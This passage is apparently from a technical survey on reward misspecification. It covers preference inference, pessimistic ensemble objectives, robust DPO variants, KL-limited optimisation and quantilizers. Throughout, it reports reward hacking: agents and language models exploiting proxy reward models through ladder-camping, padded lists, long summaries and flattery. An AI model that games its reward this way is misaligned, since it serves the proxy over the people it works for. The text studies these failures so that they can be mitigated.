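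Two papers make the mathematics more tractable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of games in which the robot can learn the human's goal from a single move. Among actions that serve the task equally well, the human picks the one that best reveals what she wants, and the robot interprets it accordingly.

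Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch an assistance game for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the judge's verdict would again be an estimated reward, which the assistant could learn to exploit. The Minecraft experiment avoids this difficulty because the true reward is progress towards a known blueprint, and the assistant's hypotheses include every possible house.

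### If the prior or the error model is wrong

Shrinkage works only if the analyst knows how unreliable each estimate is. Suppose the error for option A has a standard deviation of 2, but the analyst believes it is 0.5. The estimate of 3 then shrinks only to 2.4, so A beats B again. A's true value still averages 0.6, so the disappointment averages 1.8.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, objects to the whole Bayesian defence because a correct posterior requires the true reward function to be among the hypotheses, an assumption known as realisability. If all the hypotheses are slightly wrong, their average is also slightly wrong, and there is no obvious reason why strong optimisation should be safe for the average when it is unsafe for each of them. Developers can check predictions against experience and correct them, but only for the kinds of options they have seen often. The *AISC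 team report* points out that the actions that look best are usually unlike those in the data, so the agent has to rely on its prior.

Demski adds that even if the true reward function is on the list, the best compromise among the others could push it to its minimum unless its probability exceeds one half. An example discussed under the post is an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. If value is proportional to the number produced, the agent has no reason to make some of each, and it will produce whichever takes fewer resources to make.

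Stuart Armstrong, whose argument Demski was criticising, replied that the threshold of one half applies only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If each goal were worth the square root of its share, an even split would have an expected value of 0.71, against 0.5 for pursuing only one. An agent that knows people suffer steep losses when something they care about disappears would therefore avoid sacrificing any plausible value. Armstrong accepted that the true reward must be among the hypotheses, and proposed constructing a very large set of hypotheses to ensure this. His reply makes the defence more plausible but gives the designers more to get right in advance.

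Errors in the model of human choice can be just as damaging. Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which people compared short clips of play. They preferred clips in which the character climbed a ladder, because the ladder leads to a key. The reward model was built on the assumption that people judge only the reward earned within a clip, so it assigned a high reward to climbing the ladder itself. The trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. Van Roy proposes scoring each clip by the reward earned within it plus the value of the position in which it ends.

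### Preferences or mistakes?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights. She probably underestimated the work, as people often do. But her behaviour is also consistent with enjoying late nights of writing, and an assistant that concluded this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

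Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function can explain it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour. This holds even if the observer can predict perfectly what she will do in every situation.

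Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
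- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and fails every time.

Any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person has the reverse preferences and pursues them in reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short if the programming language is reasonable. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, citing how complicated human biases are.

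In Bayesian terms, the agent cannot use behaviour to update its beliefs about rewards until it has a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary additions "normative assumptions", because they define what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting against her own interests. The theorem therefore rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, but not inferring them with the help of such assumptions.

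Shah and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge an AI could learn. They simulated people finding their way through small mazes with various biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence. An algorithm inferred the reward function from their behaviour, and the researchers measured how much true reward one could earn by planning with it. These are averages over twelve kinds of simulated people:

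| What the algorithm assumed or learned | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people act optimally | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people act optimally apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner without such a start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem, since the algorithm learned almost nothing useful without an assumption linking behaviour to rewards. The learned planners were also less accurate because the neural network that represented them was imprecise. For simulated people with no biases, an exact planner achieved 98%, against about 87% for the learned ones, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

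Tasks with known goals also helped in the Minecraft experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building from blueprints and trained models to imitate them. These models predicted real players' actions far better than models that assumed near-optimal building. So researchers can learn how people err by giving them a goal and watching what they do. The method works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption.

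Biases can even make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what the biases are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so her path does not show which one she prefers. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Adding up rewards on different scales

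Even a perfect posterior does not determine the expected reward until someone decides how to compare the units of different reward functions. Suppose the evidence leaves two candidates, R1 with probability 0.6 and R2 with probability 0.4:

| Option | R1 | R2 | Expected reward | Expected reward if R2 is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −8 | 4.0 | −2.4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

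Multiplying R2 by three, or by any factor above 4/3, changes the choice from A to B. Yet R2 and its tripled version express the same preferences, including preferences between gambles. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theory normally lets one add a constant to a person's utility function or multiply it by a positive number. Adding a constant to R2 would not affect the choice here, because it would change every option's expected reward by the same amount. Multiplying R2 by a positive number would not affect the choice if R2 were the only reward function, but in an average it changes how much R2 counts.

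One remedy is to rescale each reward function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In this example, A and B then tie at 0.6. But the result depends on which options are included. Adding an option that nobody would choose, which scores 0 under R1 and −20 under R2, shrinks the rescaled difference between A and B under R2. A then wins by 0.83 to 0.6.

If R1 and R2 are hypotheses about the same labeller, the Bradley–Terry model puts them on one scale, because it measures rewards by how consistently people choose. However, consistency is a poor measure of importance. Someone may always choose the same font but waver between two medical treatments, and the model would then assign a larger reward gap between the fonts than between the treatments. If R1 and R2 belong to different people, the agent also needs a way to compare how much each of them cares.

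Some proposals avoid averaging. An agent could plan for the worst case, leave A and B unranked, or treat the candidate reward functions as parties negotiating in a parliament. The last idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a commenter raised it in reply to Demski.

The scale matters much less if the agent can ask which reward function is correct. Once it knows, it chooses A under R1 and B under R2, even if R2 is tripled. Tripling R2 only raises the value of the answer from 3.6 to 4.8. But asking helps only if someone knows the answer. It does not help if the person has never settled the question for herself, or if R1 and R2 are the real preferences of two different people.

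## How do pessimistic and worst-case objectives work, and what do they cost?

An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between an option that is certain to be worth 2 and one that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, because both have an expected reward of 2. A pessimistic agent scores the uncertain option lower and picks the certain one.

Pessimism requires some measure of how uncertain each score is. Developers often get one from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task that may score the same response differently. Suppose five models give response A the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and response B the scores 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 1. There are several ways to turn five scores into one:

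| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lower confidence bound: mean minus one standard deviation | 0 | 1.05 |
| Variance penalty: mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1.4 |
| CVaR: average of the worst 40% of scores | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of all outcomes, counted from the worst up. As that fraction shrinks from 100% towards zero, CVaR moves from the mean to the minimum.

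Every rule except the mean picks B. If the five scores fairly represent what each response could be worth, picking B loses half a point on average. The designer may still accept this loss if she suspects that the scores understate the uncertainty, or if a bad response does more harm than the reward scale shows. If all responses are equally uncertain, a penalty lowers every score by the same amount, so the choice stays the same.

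Confidence bounds can also come from the labels themselves. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number for each annotator's reliability. An annotator with reliability 0 chooses at random, and one with negative reliability tends to choose the worse response. The method estimates reliability and reward together and calculates a confidence interval for each response's reward. Best-of-n then returns the response whose interval has the highest lower bound. The expected shortfall from the ideal choice shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But the model assumes that all annotators share one reward function, so an annotator who wants something different looks unreliable.

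### One formula behind several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should stand in for an uncertain reward. Let p be the distribution of rewards that a response might deserve. They imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

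E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The solution uses the same step as the derivation of the best KL-regularised policy. Let Q* be the distribution p reweighted by exp(−r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary's total is then equal to

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the last average is taken over p. Only the first term depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

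−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Financial mathematicians know this quantity as the entropic risk measure. It includes three of the rules in the table as special or limiting cases:

- **Mean.** When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the average reward. Changing the distribution is too expensive for the adversary.
- **Minimum.** When β is very small, the lowest score dominates the average. With K models, the effective reward lies between the lowest score and that score plus β log K, so it approaches the minimum as β goes to zero.
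- **Variance penalty.** If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/2β.

Response A's scores are far from normal, which makes the last formula a poor approximation when β is small:

| β | Exact effective reward of A | μ − σ²/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18 |

An effective reward of −18 makes no sense when the lowest score any of the five models gave A was −2. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles. The exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and a few models provide little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance.

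The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from uncertainty alone. Averaging the factor exp(r/β) in the optimal KL-regularised policy over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of β log E[exp(r/β)]. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes a response more attractive.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Worst-case reasoning can also apply to whole reward functions. In the earlier example with two candidate reward functions, R1 and R2, the choice between A and B depended on the units of R2. Maximin picks the option whose lowest reward across the candidates is highest, instead of averaging them. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's reward and the best possible reward under the same reward function.

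| Option | R1 | R2 | Worst reward | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Both rules pick B. Neither uses the probabilities of R1 and R2, so they would also pick B if R1 were almost certainly correct.

Subtracting 20 from every R1 value doesn't change the preferences R1 represents, but the worst rewards become −8 for A, −16 for B and −20 for doing nothing, so maximin picks A. Minimax regret still picks B because regret depends only on differences within a reward function.

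Minimax regret has other weaknesses. Multiplying R1 by 1.2 doesn't change any preferences either, but it raises B's largest regret to 9.6 while A's stays at 9, so the rule switches from B to A. Adding an option can cause the same switch. Suppose a third plan is worth 14 under R1 and −30 under R2. Its regret of 31 under R2 rules it out, but it raises the best reward under R1 to 14. B's largest regret is then 10 and A's is still 9, so the rule picks A.

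Maximin's problem with added constants also affects ensembles, because two reward models can agree about every comparison while one scores every response 20 points higher. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring model, and the other has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero. When maximin is applied to whole reward functions, one can measure every reward relative to the value of doing nothing, which makes B the maximin choice again.

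### Training on labels that may be wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward model scores to lower, so pessimism has to be built into training. Some methods assume that a known fraction of the labels is wrong. Distributionally robust methods make a weaker assumption and train for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that the adversary should control only the labels. Developers know where their prompts and responses come from, whereas human judgements remain noisy however many of them one collects. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts with an estimate q of the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second, which might come from asking an AI judge the same question ten times. The adversary can replace q with any p that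 satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

where a larger ρ means less trust in the labels. The worst p lies √(ρ · q(1 − q)) away from q, unless that would take it below 0 or above 1, in the direction that contradicts the policy's current preference. The result is the usual DPO loss plus a penalty, equal to this distance times the reward gap that the policy implies between the two responses.

For ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the optimal reward gap is 2.2 under ordinary DPO and 1.4 under DPO-PRO. If q lies between about 0.35 and 0.65, DPO-PRO's penalty outweighs the evidence, and its optimal gap is zero. If six labellers prefer blunt advice and four prefer gentle advice, q is 0.6, so DPO-PRO would leave the policy unchanged.

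Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, with a small language model. They reversed some of the labels, trained the model, and had an AI judge compare its answers with the dataset's preferred answers. DrDPO is an earlier robust method whose adversary can also change the prompts and responses.

| Method | Win rate, no labels reversed | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
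|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO performs better only when 60% of the labels are reversed. The labels then favour the worse response on average, so a method does well by learning little from them. Every q in this condition lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and with ρ = 0.1 the optimal policy is the starting model. Staying with the starting model is sensible when the labels are misleading, but this result does not show that DPO-PRO can recover true preferences from noisy labels.

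DPO-PRO also outperformed ordinary DPO in a simulation of a telephone health programme for mothers run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. Health workers could call 210 of 2,100 women each week, and a language model turned instructions such as "prioritise midday calls" into a reward function for choosing whom to call. The resulting choices scored 5,797 with DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.3 and 5,465 with ordinary DPO, as measured by reward functions that people had written. Given the midday instruction, the DPO-trained model put most weight on the slot from 10:30 to 12:30, whereas the DPO-PRO model used only the slot from 12:30 to 3:00. Oddly, both methods scored higher after the researchers reversed 30% of the labels. Kim and colleagues suspect that the extra noise kept the models from fitting quirks in labels that were already unreliable.

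Even correct labels give little information about responses that are rare in the data. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO deal with this by using the probability that the data source would produce each response. Developers often don't know these probabilities. UltraFeedback's responses, for instance, come from many models, including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that works without them:

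1. Split the comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each.
2. Give each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. A response with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1% would get a weight of 1%.
3. Draw a response from one of the policies and accept it with a probability equal to its weight divided by that policy's own probability for it. If the response is rejected, draw again.

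Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most an amount proportional to √(C/N). N is the number of preference comparisons in the data, and C is the average over prompts of the sum of π*(y)²/π_data(y) over all responses y, where π_data is the unknown distribution that produced the data. C is small if the data include the responses that π* tends to give. The guarantee for plain DPO instead uses the largest value of C for any policy, so it also requires data on responses that no good policy would give. The proof for PEPO covers only the case in which every prompt and response has its own entry in a table. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text.

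The experiments are more encouraging than that bound. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87% on Mistral-7B, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. These runs used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time. Using too many policies made the results worse because each had less data to learn from.

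### The first ensemble experiments

Reward model ensembles for language models go back to 2023. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. The main ensemble consisted of five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

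In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. Eliminating it with a single proxy required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

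The difference between the rules arose partly because training on the mean let the policy drift towards responses that some of the proxies overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean and about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, varying the order of the data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

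This variety made the ensembles more useful. In one test, the largest models selected summaries of Reddit posts, and an even larger reward model was used to compare these with summaries from the starting policy. Summaries selected by five separately pretrained models won 90% of the comparisons, against 87.3% for five models from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. Taking the plain mean of the models' scores usually worked as well as the more cautious rules or better.

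Even the most varied ensembles had weaknesses that reinforcement learning exploited. About 8% of the answers in one set of training data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of the trained assistant's answers. Summaries doubled in length when they were rewarded for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when they were rewarded for factual accuracy. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

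Later, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models, with less computation. Banerjee and Gopalan proved in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (2024) that penalising uncertain rewards makes the trained policy less risky when reward models vary from one training run to the next.

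### Errors that all the models share

The benefit of adding models depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If J models have equally large errors and every pair has correlation c, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)c)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

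Shared errors also make an ensemble look more certain than it should. The expected variance between the models' scores is proportional to 1 − c, so models that make the same mistakes rarely disagree. A penalty on disagreement is therefore smallest where the ensemble gives the least protection.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its models share. If every model mistakenly gives flattering responses an extra point, the scores are the same as if flattery really were worth a point, so finding the mistake requires evidence from outside the ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that larger ensembles reduce reward hacking if their members are unbiased, but if the members share a bias, training converges to the policy that is best according to the biased average.

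Afrin and Shihab also measured correlations between real judges and found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. In their main experiment, five judges selected one of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small language model, and only 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of these differences from the mean is statistically reliable. Using all five judges improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points over using a single judge.

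Pretraining the ensemble members separately makes their errors less alike, but it takes a lot of compute and did not prevent long summaries and lists. Some tasks have answers that can be checked, which provides evidence from outside the ensemble.

A third approach measures how unfamiliar a response is, even if all the models agree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended research in this direction because ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The predictions are less accurate for unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the reward. These are the accuracies when it selected one of 512 responses:

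| What determined the choice | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, including two with problems unlike those the small network had learned from. But picking the most familiar response, without the reward model, worked almost as well as combining the reward model's score with the penalty on the first test, and better on the other two. The reward model therefore added little on the first test and made results worse on the others. In one example, it ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved this answer down to 996th, probably because it lacked the required format, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

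Because familiarity is an imperfect guide to quality, the penalty also rejects excellent responses that are unusual, and it cannot detect a shared bias towards something common, such as flattery. Making the small network larger improved its predictions of the features but led to worse responses being selected, because it could then predict the features of strange responses too.

### How much pessimism, and about what?

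A variance penalty works well only if the variance is estimated accurately. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models the typical error of that estimate is 71% of the true variance. Standard training data also omit how confident the judges were, so a judge who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. The proposed remedy is to record the judges' confidence and train with a loss such as the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct.

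Their formula also sets the weight on the variance without tuning, at 1/(2β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. In one of the reinforcement learning runs by Coste and colleagues, the KL weight was 0.01 and the variance weight was 0.1, whereas the formula would have set the variance weight to 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuned weights may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, and they allow the adversary's β to differ from the policy's. That is reasonable, but the designer then has to choose the adversary's β. Coste and colleagues did find that a range of penalty weights worked about equally well.

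The choice of hypotheses is harder to test. Suppose a response is almost certainly worth 2, but under one hypothesis, which has a one-in-a-million probability, it is worth −100. The expected reward barely changes, and CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes drops by only 0.001. But the exponential average with β = 1 gives an effective reward of about −86, and the minimum is −100. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR and similar measures when extreme rewards are not so rare, because estimates of the exponential average are then unstable.

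Averaging depends on a prior, which can be as arbitrary as the set of hypotheses in a worst-case rule. But adding one absurd hypothesis with a tiny probability does little to an average, while it can completely determine a minimum. Worst-case rules therefore need a carefully chosen set of hypotheses. In an ensemble, the set is whatever models the developers happened to train.

### When caution ends in inaction

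As the set of hypotheses grows, maximin tends towards doing nothing, because with enough hypotheses every useful action is harmful under at least one. Suppose the earlier table had a third reward function that gave B a value of −1 and doing nothing a value of 0. Maximin would choose to do nothing because B's worst reward would be −1, even though B is good under both of the original reward functions. Minimax regret is less prone to this because it counts missed opportunities. For example, doing nothing has a regret of 12 under R1.

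For a language model, doing nothing usually means staying close to the reference policy. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier best-of-n method that keeps the whole distribution of selected responses near the original. That method prevents accuracy from falling as n grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it discourages good unusual responses along with bad ones. Penalising each response separately is meant to avoid this. A model could also say that it is unsure. Barla and colleagues suggest that PEPO could answer "I do not know" if it has not accepted a response after a set number of attempts.

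Inaction can also be temporary. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes algorithms that keep an existing policy until the data support a change. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, and the algorithm adopts a new policy only if it can limit the probability of making that measure worse to some small δ. The researchers simulated insulin treatment for a person with type 1 diabetes, where the undesirable outcome was dangerously low blood sugar. In 200 trials, a standard algorithm always changed the treatment and often made low blood sugar more common. The cautious algorithm never made it more common, and could improve the treatment after three to six months of data.

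This reply to the objection works if new data keep arriving and the existing policy is tolerable in the meantime. The user must also have anticipated the harm, because the guarantee covers only the behaviour she defined.

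## Does optimising an estimated reward less strongly give better results?

Pessimistic methods lower the scores of uncertain options. Another approach keeps the scores unchanged but limits how strongly training optimises the policy for them. The KL penalty in standard training already does this, and its weight β controls how tight the limit is.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses a small example to show how much results depend on β. A chatbot can answer a prompt in three ways. The estimated reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour.

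| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Response 3 is the worst but has the highest estimated reward. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, which gives these results:

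| β | Share of response 3 | Average estimated reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

In the table, the estimated reward keeps rising as β falls, but true acceptability peaks near β = 0.035, and below about 0.008 the policy is worse than with no optimisation. A reward gap has little effect on the policy until β falls to about the size of the gap. The estimate ranks responses 1 and 2 correctly, with a large gap of 0.14, so moderate optimisation moves probability from 2 to 1. It ranks responses 3 and 1 in the wrong order, but the gap is only 0.02, so this error has little effect until β is close to 0.02.

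The first small step helps whenever the estimated and true rewards have a positive covariance over the reference policy's responses. Researchers call such an estimate a correlated proxy. For large β, the average true reward changes by approximately the covariance divided by β. Here the covariance is 0.0097, and the gain at β = 1 is 0.0096. The correlation in Gans's example is 0.88, which most developers would consider excellent. It is this high because response 3 is too rare to affect it much.

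### Picking at random from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits optimisation in another way. Her quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, for example the actions a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the resulting probabilities Q(a):

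- D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off
- 0 for actions below it
- whatever probability is left over for an action on the cut-off itself.

With q = 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among actions D might produce.

Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), zero or more, which the estimated reward leaves out. By construction, Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, and therefore

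Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds regardless of which actions are harmful or how the errors are distributed.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's article, mentions an agent that trades shares without caring whether it crashes the market. If one in 10,000 orders placed by human traders causes a crash, and a crash costs 1,000, their expected cost is 0.1 per order. A 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 per order, which it reaches only if all the crash-causing orders rank in the top 1%. A maximiser might place such an order every time, at a cost of 1,000 per order.

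No rule that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base cost has a higher estimated reward than a quantilizer. If a rule makes some action t times as likely as D does, and all the cost falls on that action, the rule's expected cost is t times the base cost. A rule with this guarantee therefore cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as D does. A quantilizer gets the most estimated reward within this limit because it makes the top-ranked actions 1/q times as likely as D does, until the probabilities add up to 1.

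In Gans's example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives response 3 4% of the time and response 1 otherwise. Its average acceptability is 0.88, slightly above the best average with the KL penalty. With q = 0.1 the average is 0.80, and with q = 0.02 the agent always gives response 3.

A chatbot developer could build a quantilizer by drawing 100 responses from the reference policy, ranking them with the reward model and returning one of the top ten at random. The average harm of those ten is at most a tenth of the total harm of all 100, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference policy. By the same reasoning, the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee when n is in the thousands.

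### What the guarantee leaves open

The right q depends on the base distribution's expected hidden cost, k. Carey states the guarantee as the quantilizer's average estimated reward minus k/q. Suppose estimated rewards under D are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.02. The guarantee is then 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q, which is 0.48 for pure imitation (q = 1), 0.80 for q = 0.2 and −0.01 for q = 0.02. If k were 0.5 or more, imitation would give the highest guarantee. But k is hard to estimate, because it measures what the designer failed to put into the estimated reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, raises this difficulty and warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

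The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection against harms that are already common there. If a reference policy flatters the user in 30% of its responses, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so in all of them, because the guarantee allows up to ten times the base rate. A base distribution of cautious, ordinary actions reduces this problem but also makes excellent unusual actions hard to reach. Suppose a human researcher would propose a certain cure with a probability of one in a trillion. A quantilizer would need a q of about that size to find it reliably, and the guarantee would then allow about a trillion times the expected harm of the base distribution.

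Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the estimated reward leaving out only costs, not benefits. If half of the top-ranked actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the hidden values of all other actions bring the base average to zero, the quantilizer is safe. But the ranking could equally well select actions with a hidden cost of 100 and discard the beneficial ones. If hidden values have no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden costs are limited, either imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

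Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and an agent sampling from the base distribution would take each with a probability of 10%. Its chance of causing the disaster is one in ten billion. If each of these steps ranks in the top tenth of options at the time, an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at every step will take all ten with certainty. The guarantee then limits the increase in expected harm only to a factor of 10¹⁰, instead of 10 for a single choice. The limit stays at 10 if the harms from separate steps add up, because each step's harm then has its own bound.

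A designer can avoid the multiplication by applying the quantilizer once, to whole ten-step plans. The factor for the whole plan is then 10, but this allows very little optimisation at each step. If the optimisation is spread evenly over the ten steps, it is equivalent to picking from the top 79% of actions each time.

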